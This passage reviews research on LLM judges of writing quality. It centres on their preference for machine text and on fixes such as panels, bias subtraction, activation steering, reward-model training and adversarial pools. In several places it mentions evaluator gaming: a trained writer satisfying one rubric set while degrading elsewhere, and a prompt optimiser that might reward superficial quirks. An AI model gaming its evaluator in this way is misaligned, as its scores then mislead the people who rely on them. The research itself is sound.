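Panels do reduce strong self-preference. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote. On its own, GPT-5 had been 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. With the panel, this ratio fell to 4.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On the instruction-following test, where the bias was already small, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

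*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model was the biggest source of disagreement between judges, ahead of the prompt and the rating scale. A panel can average out this kind of disagreement, but it can't correct an error that most of its members make.

For example, take 1,000 invented pairs in which experts preferred the human text. Each of three judges wrongly picks the machine text in 200 of them, and the majority decides. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two judges are wrong about a given pair is:

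3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The panel is therefore wrong on 104 pairs, about half as many as a single judge.

Now suppose that 150 of the machine texts are so polished that they fool all three judges. Each judge still makes 200 errors, but only the other 50 are independent. The panel gets all 150 wrong, plus about 8 where two judges happen to make the same mistake. Adding more judges barely helps:

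| Number of judges | Panel's errors if independent | Panel's errors if 150 are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 104 | 158 |
| 9 | 20 | 150 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to express this as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. In the example with shared errors, r is about 0.71, so three judges are worth only 1.2 independent votes.

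Kohli measured r for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers to 1,000 such questions with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation r was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of gaps like this. The result was similar when the judges chose between two answers.

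Judges from different companies made many of the same errors on Kohli's tasks, none of which compared human with machine text. Żatuchin's results suggest that favouring machine text is another error they share.

Majority voting can strengthen a preference that the judges share. If three judges each independently choose the machine text in 80% of pairs, the panel will choose it in about 90%. If people would have chosen it in 36%, the panel is further from them than any single judge. The choice of judges also matters, since Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

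### Removing differences in style and length

If judges respond to style, one solution is to give both texts the same style. A model rewrites each text without changing its content, and the judge compares the rewritten versions. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which this reduced self-preference by a third to a half. The remaining self-preference could come from differences in content or from style that the rewriting didn't remove.

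Rewriting is riskier when a person wrote one of the texts. The model may fix weak arguments or lose details, and the judge would then be comparing something the person didn't write. Rewriting also makes no sense for stories, where style is part of the quality. It seems better suited to product descriptions or reviews of research papers, where the content matters more than the prose.

Removing formatting is safer, because ordinary software can strip headings and bullet points without changing the words. Soumik recommends doing this before comparing models but didn't test it. Stripping the formatting should eliminate the bias in the Markdown pairs, where the answers differed only in layout. It would probably help less with creative writing, where Claude had no style bias and GPT-4o preferred plain prose.

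Length can be controlled by comparing only texts of similar length, or by a correction afterwards. Soumik mentions one by Dubois and colleagues (2024), known as length-controlled win rates. A simple version fits this formula to the judge's choices:

log-odds of choosing the machine text = a + b × (difference in length)

Setting the length difference to zero leaves a, the judge's preference at equal length. If a judge chooses the machine text 70% of the time and a is 0.4, the judge would choose the machine text about 60% of the time if both texts were the same length.

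Correcting for length can remove real quality along with the bias, because longer texts often contain more. Soumik separated the two by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. Llama and both Gemini models preferred the padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred the unpadded ones. But all five judges chose the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time. A blanket length penalty would therefore be wrong for Claude, and with any judge it could penalise an answer for being complete.

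### Subtracting an estimated bias

Another approach is to measure the bias on a sample with human verdicts and subtract it from later results. If a judge picks the machine text 8 points more often than humans do in the sample, and later picks it in 66% of new pairs, the corrected estimate is 58%.

This corrects the average but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. Correcting individual scores would require knowing which texts are machine-written, and teachers and employers usually don't know this. This is less of a problem for an AI developer comparing human and machine texts of known origin.

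The estimate also has to come from material similar to the text being judged. With GPT-4 as the writer, *AI-AI Bias* reported a preference for machine text of 53 points for products but 17 for abstracts. Subtracting the product figure from the abstract result would give an apparent preference of 36 points for human text.

A poor estimate of a judge's bias can make a correction harmful even on the right material. Awuni and colleagues had two estimates of the Qwen judge's bias towards its own family, 7.6 points and an inflated 16. Subtracting the inflated estimate would have penalised Qwen models for writing well.

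Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that, if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, this kind of correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

### Changing the judge's activations

With an open model, researchers can intervene while it is judging. *Breaking the Mirror* did this with Llama 3.1 8B and summaries of 1,000 news articles. The team used majority votes by Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to decide which of Llama's choices were fair, then calculated:

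correction = average activations in fair choices − average activations in biased choices

They added a small multiple of this correction to one of Llama's middle layers as it compared new summaries. A second method searched directly for an addition that made the fair choice more likely. As a baseline, the team also retrained Llama on the panel's verdicts. The table shows how often each method changed Llama's choice when the prompt didn't reveal who wrote the summaries:

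| Method | Wrongly chose its own summary | Rightly chose its own summary | Rightly chose GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Direct search | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Retraining | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A good correction would score high in the first column and low in the other two. The difference of averages mostly made Llama reject its own summaries, whether or not they were better. The direct search reversed about half of the choices that had been right.

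Even the 97% may not be an improvement. People who checked the panel's verdicts agreed with 80% of them overall, but with only 44% of those in the first column, the cases that the panel counted as bias. People apparently sided with Llama in most of those cases, so reversing nearly all of them could move the judge further from human opinion.

Using this method against machine-text preference would require pairs in which the judge wrongly chose machine text over human text, ideally with experts deciding which choices were wrong. Anyone with enough of those pairs could also use them to retrain the judge. In this experiment, retraining corrected only half as many of the supposedly biased choices as this method did, but it did far less damage to the good ones.

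## Training judges on expert writing and expert ratings

Retraining a judge requires many pairs of texts, each with a winner determined by something other than the judge itself. Researchers have used three sources for these pairs: experts' edits of machine drafts, readers' votes on stories, and published writing, which they assume is better than what a model would write in its place.

### The pairwise training loss

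A reward model gives each text a number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns a pair of these numbers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training then lowers a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the known result:

loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

Suppose an expert prefers a human essay to a machine one, but the reward model scores the human essay 1.0 and the machine essay 2.0. With these scores, the model assigns a probability of only 27% to the expert's preference, so the loss is 1.31. Training raises the preferred essay's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the opposite preference (here 73%). With a step size of 0.5, the scores move to 1.37 and 1.63.

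| Human essay (winner) | Machine essay (loser) | Predicted chance that the human essay wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 1.37 | 1.63 | 43% | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 88% | 0.13 |

Training changes a text's score by changing the model's parameters, so the scores of similar texts change too. This is how the model learns to judge texts it hasn't seen.

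The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The loss also doesn't depend on why the winner won. If a person wrote every winner in the training data, the model can lower its loss by learning any feature that separates human from machine text, whether or not readers care about it.

### Expert edits

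In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained judges on LAMP, a collection of 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited. They treated each edited paragraph as better than its draft. Both versions say much the same thing, so the judge has to learn from the edits (about eight per paragraph) rather than from differences in topic or plot.

The best judge was built on ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. It was trained on 1,000 of the LAMP samples to pick the edited paragraph from a pair and to predict each paragraph's quality score from 1 to 10. It did better than versions of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B trained on the same data.

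To test these judges, the team combined five existing datasets into the Writing Quality benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs. Synthetic Mirror compares human with machine text, Style Mimic compares two human texts, and LM Arena compares two machine texts. LAMP and Art or Artifice include both human-machine and machine-machine pairs. The labels come from experts, except for LM Arena's, which come from the public. The table shows how often each judge picked the labelled winner, in percent:

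| Judge | Synthetic Mirror | LAMP test | Art or Artifice | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on edits | 99.8 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Pangram (AI detector) | 100.0 | 56.5 | 72.6 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 85.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o, shown five examples | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.8 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| o1 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
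| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5 | 39.2 | 54.9 | 47.3 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 37.8 | 56.2 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

Apart from o3, the untrained language models scored close to chance or below it, largely because of their results on Synthetic Mirror. Pangram, which detects AI text and does not measure quality, got every pair in that set right, so the human text must be the labelled winner in practically all of them. GPT-4o scored 7.5%, which means it chose the machine text over 92% of the time. Measured against the labels, that is a machine-text preference of more than +90 points.

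The same fact makes the trained judge's lead less impressive, because it could have scored 99.8% by spotting machine text rather than judging quality. The LAMP test is also similar to the judge's training data. On the other three datasets, the trained judge averages 66.3%, below o3's 70.8%.

A test with nine professional writers gives better evidence that the trained judge measures quality. Models fine-tuned on the experts' edits produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and the trained judge picked the best. The writers then ranked the original draft, a random edited version and the judge's pick from best to worst. The judge's picks ranked 1.58 on average, compared with 2.09 for the random versions and 2.26 for the drafts.

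When two texts scored within half a point of each other, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the gap was over three points. But models had written and edited all of these texts, so the test shows that the judge can rank machine text but doesn't show whether it treats human and machine text fairly.

LAMP contains repaired machine paragraphs but no outstanding human ones, so Chakrabarty and colleagues later added 180 published paragraphs and retrained the judge. They gave a score of 10 to paragraphs by five award-winning authors and 7.5 to paragraphs that creative writing students had published in literary magazines. The new judge gave a median score of 8.9 to passages by 50 award-winning authors and between 4.8 and 6.6 to passages that models wrote from short prompts. With much more detailed prompts, the newest models scored about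 7 and creative writing students scored 8.6.

These results are harder to interpret because the team based the new scores on who wrote each paragraph. Every added human-written paragraph got a high score, which may have taught the judge to treat signs of human authorship as signs of quality.

### Reader votes

Votes are cheaper than expert edits. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, used a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Two stories answering the same prompt form a pair, and the one with more votes wins. Popularity also depends on timing and length, so the team applied several filters:

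- Each story needed at least 10 votes, and the loser could have at most three-quarters as many as the winner.
- The winner had to be the later post, so that it hadn't simply had longer to collect votes.
- The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

The filters left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. They mattered more than the amount of data. A small Llama model trained on a far larger set without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. Without the length filter, it levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

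The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 70%, DeepSeek-R1 71%, and Llama 3.1 8B only 58%. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama with the Bradley-Terry loss raised its accuracy to 78%. A Qwen model trained to output only "A" or "B" did about as well, but training models to explain their choice before giving it lowered accuracy to 72%.

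The votes measure what this forum's users enjoy, which is only partly writing quality. In a separate analysis of the pairs, Fein and colleagues found that introspective narrators, self-referential storytelling and witty dialogue tended to win, while long passages of world-building tended to lose. Features like these predicted 61% of the results.

People wrote all the stories in LitBench, so its accuracy figures don't show whether voting data can correct a preference for machine text. In one of two more relevant tests, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six online workers preferred its best story to its worst 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin between the best and worst of 64 stories, although Fein and colleagues reported in the 2025 preprint that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

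The other test used the Writing Quality benchmark. On Style Mimic, where both texts are human, the judge trained on votes scored 66.8%, about the same as the judge trained on expert edits. On Synthetic Mirror it scored 50.2%, much better than GPT-4o's 7.5%, but it still picked the machine text in about half of the pairs where the label favours the human one. Training on reader votes seems to have taught the judge some of what experts value in human prose, but not how to recognise weak machine prose.

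*EnGRICH* (2026) trains judges with human critiques, using LitBench data, and reports accuracy on LitBench's test pairs and on LM Arena. Neither test compares human with machine text, so a judge could score higher on both tests and still favour machine writing.

*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) shows how much training can help a small judge with the narrower task of checking whether a text meets detailed writing requirements. On the hardest of three measures, an untrained 7-billion-parameter judge scored 60.9 and a trained reward model of the same size scored 78.0. An untrained judge ten times larger scored 78.7, and human annotators scored 79.4.

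### Learning rubrics from published writing

Published writing is far more plentiful than expert edits. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues use it in a method called RL-XAR, short for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. The judge model itself doesn't change. What the method learns is a prompt that tells a model how to write the rubric for each text, and the judge then scores with that rubric. The full loop has six steps:

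1. Take a passage by an expert, along with the text around it. For a research paper this is one section and the rest of the paper. For a story it is about 300 words and the 2,500 words before them.
2. Have a model write its own version of the passage at a similar length.
3. Have a model use the prompt to write a rubric for the passage. A judge scores both versions from 0 to 10, and the gap is the expert's score minus the model's.
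4. Show another model, the optimiser, the current prompt and the cases where the expert did worst, and ask it to revise the prompt so that the gap widens. Repeat this several times and keep the best prompt.
5. Train the writer, using its scores under the learned rubrics as the reward.
6. Go back to step 2 with the newly trained writer, and stop when the optimiser can no longer find a gap.

The optimiser could easily cheat by adding a rule that rewards some quirk of human text, so Li and colleagues give it the scores, the names of the criteria and the judge's short reasons, but not the passages. They instruct it to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". They also limit the part of the prompt it can edit to about 1,600 words, so it has to merge rules instead of adding new ones indefinitely.

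The team first tried steps 1 to 4 on 52 sections from 13 papers, using eight papers to revise the prompt and five for validation. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the competing sections and the rubrics and acted as judge, while Kimi K2.6 revised the prompt. On the validation papers, the gap started at −4.2 points, meaning the judge strongly preferred the machine sections. It became positive at the fourth revision and peaked at +2.76 at the fifth.

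Most of this change came from lower scores for the machine sections, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The average for the published sections rose only from 3.4 to 5.0. The peak is also slightly inflated, because it is the best of several results on just 20 sections.

As optimisers, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 both found prompts that favoured the published sections, but Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to do so.

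### What the learned rubrics reward

The original prompt produced checklists of a paper's contents, which favoured the machine sections. The best revised prompt instead suggests these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 35–40% | Keeping out material that belongs in another section |
| Selection | 25–30% | Choosing the few points this section needs and connecting them |
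| Concision | 15–20% | No padding, repetition or general truths |
| Precision | 10–15% | Exact detail where the section calls for it |

Leaving out material that doesn't belong in a section counts as a strength. An abstract should describe the contribution without formulas or lists of datasets, and a related-work section shouldn't mention the authors' own method. One minor detail in the wrong place limits the scope score to 5 out of 10.

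Much of this is sensible editorial advice, but some rules are stricter than normal academic practice. For example, the prompt forbids exact results in an abstract "beyond broad gains", although many good abstracts include a key number. It also describes misplaced detail as something models use to win unfairly, so it is partly a list of machine habits. The published sections averaged only 5.0 out of 10 under these rubrics, which suggests that experts often break the rules too.

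### Three rounds of training on papers

For the full loop, the team trained Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on 2,244 sections from 561 papers. They learned three rounds of rubrics, each aimed at the weaknesses of the writer at that point, but trained only on the first two and kept the third for testing. GPT-5.6, which hadn't judged during training, scored the results. The scores below are scaled so that the published sections get 10:

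| Writer | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Round 3 rubrics | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published sections | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

Li and colleagues rank writers by their worst score on any set of rubrics, so that a model can't win by satisfying only one set. By this measure, the trained Qwen came first among the models. On the third set, the only one it hadn't trained on, it tied with Claude Opus 5.5. This is still a strong result for a model of its size, particularly since that set was designed to expose its remaining faults.

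The row for one round of training shows why a single set of rubrics isn't enough. The writer's score under the first set rose from 8.1 to 11.0, above the published sections' score, but its score under the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. The writer had learned to satisfy the first set partly by getting worse in ways that set didn't measure.

The second set of rubrics, by contrast, caught the newly trained writer's faults but scored output from most other models, including the untrained Qwen, above the published sections. Rubrics that target the latest writer can therefore stop catching older kinds of machine text, which is one reason to keep a pool of past outputs.

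### Stories and Wikipedia articles

The story experiment used public-domain novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. The team preferred less widely read books and dropped passages that a model could reproduce from memory. After one round, Qwen's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, again with published text at 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. The comparison favours Qwen because it had trained on these rubrics and the other models hadn't.

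The rubrics also missed some obvious changes in style. Training raised the writer's average sentence length from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the published passages. Its semicolon use rose from 0.15 to 1.4 per 100 words, compared with 0.9 in the published text. The novels are old enough to be out of copyright, so the writer may have been exaggerating the habits of older prose.

Li and colleagues largely corrected this by multiplying the rubric score by a second score, which ordinary software calculates from 12 features such as sentence length and punctuation. The second score is higher when a passage is closer to the published text on these features. Average sentence length fell to 20 words and semicolons to 0.9, with no loss in the rubric score.

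Training worked much less well for Wikipedia. Qwen's score for writing sections of highly rated articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues suggest that the model or the judge used in training was too weak. Another likely reason is that Qwen saw only the article's title and the section heading, so it had to know the facts already, and training on rubrics improves a model's writing more easily than its knowledge.

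### Small human tests

To check whether people also preferred the trained writer, members of the team compared its text with the untrained Qwen's without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained writer 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on story continuations. They found that the untrained Qwen crammed too much detail into paper sections and relied on clichéd similes in stories.

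These margins are too large to be chance, but the tests are small and the judges weren't independent. People who have spent months studying a set of faults may notice them especially quickly, and they can still recognise the style when the labels are hidden. Both comparisons were also between two versions of the same model, so they show that training improved Qwen, but not that its writing matches expert writing or that the learned rubrics judge human and machine text fairly.

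*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which presents a different method of using rubrics to train small models to write fiction, had three professional annotators compare 500 pairs each. They preferred the trained model to its untrained version 70.5% of the time, which is a smaller margin than 19 to 1 but a much more reliable result.

### Weaker judges can't apply the rubrics

A good rubric doesn't help if the judge can't tell whether a text meets it. Li and colleagues gave the same learned rubrics to four judges and measured the gap between published text and Muse Spark 1.1's versions. These are the averages across the rubrics tested in each area, where a positive number favours the published text:

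| Judge | Papers | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | +1.3 | +4.6 | +2.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +1.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.8, used in training | +1.2 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, did as well as the others on papers but preferred the machine text on stories and Wikipedia articles. This may be because the main rule for papers is easy to check. Even a small model can notice a dataset listed in an abstract, but deciding whether a paragraph keeps a novelist's voice is harder.

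A school or small company that runs a cheap judge can't assume that a rubric developed with a stronger judge will work, so it would need to test the rubric on its own material first.

### Using human stories to train the writer

Expert writing can also go directly into the writer's training. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on prompts for 1,388 published short stories. For each prompt, the model wrote five stories and the team added the human one. A judge scored all six with a fixed rubric, which penalises faults such as stock phrases and predictable plots. The human story then influenced training by this amount:

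influence = α × (human story's score − average score of the model's stories) / spread of the model's scores

The team raised α from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. Suppose α is 0.4 and the writer model's stories average 0.4 with a spread of 0.1. If the judge gives the human story 0.6, the story's influence is +0.8 and training makes the writer model more likely to produce similar text. If the judge gives it only 0.3, its influence is −0.4 and training makes similar text less likely.

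Training a model with human stories works well when the judge rates those stories above the model's own. GPT-5.4, which judged the final results, gave the human stories 68.7 and the untrained model 18.5. Training with the human stories raised the model's score to 52.1, compared with 49.7 without them. The benefit was larger for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words (44.1 against 37.7), but both comparisons rest on one training run per version. Training the model only to imitate the human stories lowered its score to −60.6.

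But GPT-5.4 scored its own stories at 72.4, above the human ones. Self-preference may explain part of this, but Gemini 3 Flash also ranked GPT-5.4's stories above the human ones in pairwise comparisons. If the writer being trained were as strong as GPT-5.4, these judges would often push it away from the human example. Rajendhran and colleagues avoid this problem mainly by training a weak writer, whereas RL-XAR is designed to correct the judging first.

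### When the human text is not better

RL-XAR always labels the expert's passage as the winner. This avoids the need for human ratings, but some of the labels will be wrong. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, expert readers preferred the prompted models' excerpts in 17% of pairs, which suggests that roughly one label in six would be wrong. A judge can still learn from labels with that much noise.

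With fine-tuning on the authors' books, however, the experts preferred the machine excerpts in 62% of pairs, so labels that always marked the human text as better would be wrong for most pairs. In the larger companion study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, readers with creative writing training also favoured the fine-tuned model, by odds of 1.9 to one on quality and 8.2 to one on matching the author's style. A judge trained on such labels would learn to reject writing that experts prefer.

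Each round of the RL-XAR loop is meant to produce a better writer, so the loop moves towards this situation. Training ends when the optimiser can no longer find a gap, which should help. But an optimiser told to widen the gap may do so by penalising something harmless, and the loop would then continue after the writer had caught up.

Better human text also wins by more. When Li and colleagues applied their learned rubrics to papers of different writing quality, the human sections beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for the best papers, 0.95 for middling ones and 0.37 for the weakest. This pattern is expected if the rubrics measure quality. However, Muse Spark 1.1, rather than people, rated the papers' writing quality. Even the weakest papers beat GPT-5.6, which is also a little suspicious because a bonus for human authorship would produce the same result.

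There is stronger evidence that the stories and Wikipedia articles are good, since prize committees and Wikipedia's editors chose them. But a novelist's prize doesn't guarantee that each 300-word passage is better than a strong model's attempt. A fairly inexpensive safeguard would be to have independent experts compare a sample of the pairs in every round, without knowing who wrote which text. If they began to prefer the machine text often, the team would know to stop automatically labelling the human version as better.

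## Retraining judges on machine text that earlier judges accepted

A judge learns the faults of the machine text in its training data, and newer generators may have different faults. RL-XAR deals with this by learning new rubrics each time its writer improves. A similar loop could retrain the judge itself, using the machine text that each judge wrongly accepts to train the next one.

### How trained judges go out of date

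Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how well judges assess answers from newer generators. They used maths problems, which have checkable answers, and divided nine open models into two groups by ability. The older or weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer or stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to the same problem by the same model, so they couldn't pick the right one by recognising a model's style.

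The team then trained three small models as judges, using 70,000 examples from one group or the other. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge picked the right answer in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%. These results are for the training method that usually worked best, in which judges learned to imitate correct explanations and to prefer them to incorrect ones.

| Judge | Trained on older models, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older |
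|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 68.5 |

The drop from the first column to the second overstates how outdated the judges had become. Even before training, the same three models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer answers, so those answers were harder to judge. Comparing the second and third columns is fairer because both judges are tested on the same answers. Training on newer answers raised scores by 4.0 to 7.6 points in this comparison, and it helped at least slightly with every model and training method tested. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, at 1.3 to 4.4 points.

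In Singh and colleagues' study, judges trained only on newer answers still did well on older ones, losing at most 3.3 points and sometimes gaining compared with judges trained on the older answers. This slightly weakens the case for storing old machine text. In RL-XAR, however, rubrics aimed at the newly trained writer accepted other machine text. One difference is that RL-XAR's writer had trained on rewards from earlier rubrics, while the generators in Singh and colleagues' study had not trained against the judges. Old examples probably matter most when a generator is adapting to the judge.

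Updating an old judge would take less compute than training a new one, but it worked less well. After one extra pass over the newer answers, the updated judges were still 3.7 to 4.3 points less accurate than judges trained on those answers from the start, and Ministral had not improved at all. The paper's discussion is more positive about updating than these accuracies support. The comparison does slightly favour the new judges, which had three passes over the newer answers.

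New problems matter as well as new generators. Mistral 24B judged new answers correctly 81% of the time when it had seen the problem in training, but 71% when it hadn't. A judge retrained on the same prompts every round could therefore look better than it is.

This study supports retraining judges regularly, but it does not show whether retraining reduces a preference for machine text over human text, because models wrote every answer.

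### The adversarial pool

An adversarial pool is a stored set of machine texts that earlier judges wrongly accepted. The procedure below combines parts that researchers have tested separately:

1. Collect good human texts, along with the prompt or context for each, and reserve some for testing.
2. Have several current generators write their own versions at a similar length.
3. Show the judge each human and machine pair in both orders, and keep the pairs where it chooses the machine text both times.
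4. Have qualified readers compare the texts in those pairs without knowing who wrote which.
5. Where the readers prefer the human text, add the pair to the pool. Where they prefer the machine text, store the pair separately as a correct acceptance.
6. Train the next judge on a mixture of new pool entries, old pool entries, correct acceptances and pairs of human texts with known winners.
7. Test the new judge on the reserved texts, then go back to step 2 with new prompts and the latest generators.

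Step 6 can use the Bradley-Terry loss in every round, with only the data changing.

The selection in step 3 makes it riskier than usual to assume that the human text is always better. A developer might make that assumption to skip step 4, which is the most expensive part.

### One round with numbers

Take 1,000 invented pairs, and suppose the judge's verdicts never depend on the order of the texts. If readers compared all the pairs, the results would be:

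| | Readers prefer machine | Readers prefer human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses machine | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Judge chooses human | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The judge chooses the machine text in 60% of pairs and the readers in 30%, so its machine-text preference is +30 points.

In practice the readers see only the 600 pairs in the top row. They confirm 360 mistakes, which go into the pool, and 240 correct acceptances. Without this check, the developer would wrongly label the machine text as worse in those 240 pairs, or 40% of the 600. Labelling the machine text as worse in every pair of the full set would be wrong only 30% of the time. The error rate is higher among accepted pairs because even a biased judge can partly distinguish better machine text from worse. It accepts 80% of the machine texts that deserve to win and 51% of those that don't.

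If readers are wrong about 10% of the pairs, the pool will contain 324 real mistakes by the earlier judges and 24 good machine texts. About 7% of its labels will then be wrong, which is few enough to train a judge on.

The training data needs to include the correct acceptances. The human text wins every comparison in the pool, so a judge trained only on the pool could get every example right by always choosing human text. On the original 1,000 pairs, that judge would have a machine-text preference of −30 points, which is as far from the readers as before but in the other direction.

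The loop also misses the 60 pairs where the judge wrongly rejected the machine text, because nobody reads the 400 pairs in the bottom row. Checking a random 100 of those would reveal about 15 such mistakes and show the developer if the number started to grow.

Suppose the next judge sees 1,000 new pairs of similar difficulty. It wrongly accepts 140 machine texts and correctly accepts 225. It now chooses the machine text in 36.5% of pairs, a preference of +6.5 points. Its total mistakes fall from 420 to 215. The readers have only 365 pairs to check, and the pool grows to 500.

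If the generators improve until readers prefer the machine text in most pairs, more of the judge's acceptances in later rounds will be correct and the pool will grow slowly. That wouldn't necessarily mean the judge had failed, but it would be a reason to stop collecting or to find better human writing.

### Learning from mistakes without retraining

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, used a similar loop to improve a judge's prompt without changing its parameters. The task was to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival. One model wrote poor greetings meant to pass as good ones, and a second model, the judge, labelled greetings as good or bad. When a label was wrong, a third model compared it with the correct one, diagnosed the mistake and suggested improvements to the judge's instructions.

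The team tested the judge on 1,000 greetings that internet users had often clicked on and copied, and 1,000 that they had mostly ignored. The reported precision and recall imply these counts:

| Judge | Unpopular greetings wrongly accepted | Popular greetings wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Without the diagnosis step | About 456 | 9 |
| With the diagnosis step | About 267 | 23 |

Learning from diagnosed mistakes removed about 40% of the wrong acceptances and added few wrong rejections. The comparison measures only the effect of the diagnosis step, because both versions included the model that wrote deceptive greetings. Popularity is a rough measure of quality, and the test did not compare human writing with machine writing.

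*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) updates a model that writes rubrics each time the generator changes. The rubric writer sees several of the generator's latest answers and writes yes-or-no criteria to separate them. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the basic reward for that criterion is:

v × (1 − v)

The reward is highest when half of the answers pass and zero when they all pass or all fail, so it favours criteria that distinguish between answers. But it doesn't depend on which answers are better, so reversing every "yes" and "no" would leave it unchanged. To fix this, the method adds a second reward for ranking a separate set of answers in their known order of quality.

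The adversarial pool needs human readers for the same reason. New machine text can show where a judge needs to make finer distinctions, but the judgement of which text is better has to come from an outside source.

### Critiques that had passed other judges

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes the closest example of a judge trained on machine text that earlier judges had accepted. It uses LMCA, a dataset of critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. People and models wrote the critiques, and human experts rated them. Machine-written critiques entered the dataset only if they passed a filter that used judge models, so the weak ones that remained were somewhat more likely to be ones that judges overrate.

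The team trained Qwen 3.6-27B to rate a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The judge's score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each and scaled from 0 to 1. The judge doesn't need to write out its reasoning, so the experts' ratings were enough to train on. Training moved the model's probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so small errors were penalised less than large ones.

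One of the five test sets had 100 critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of weak critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or above before training | Scored 0.9 or above after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

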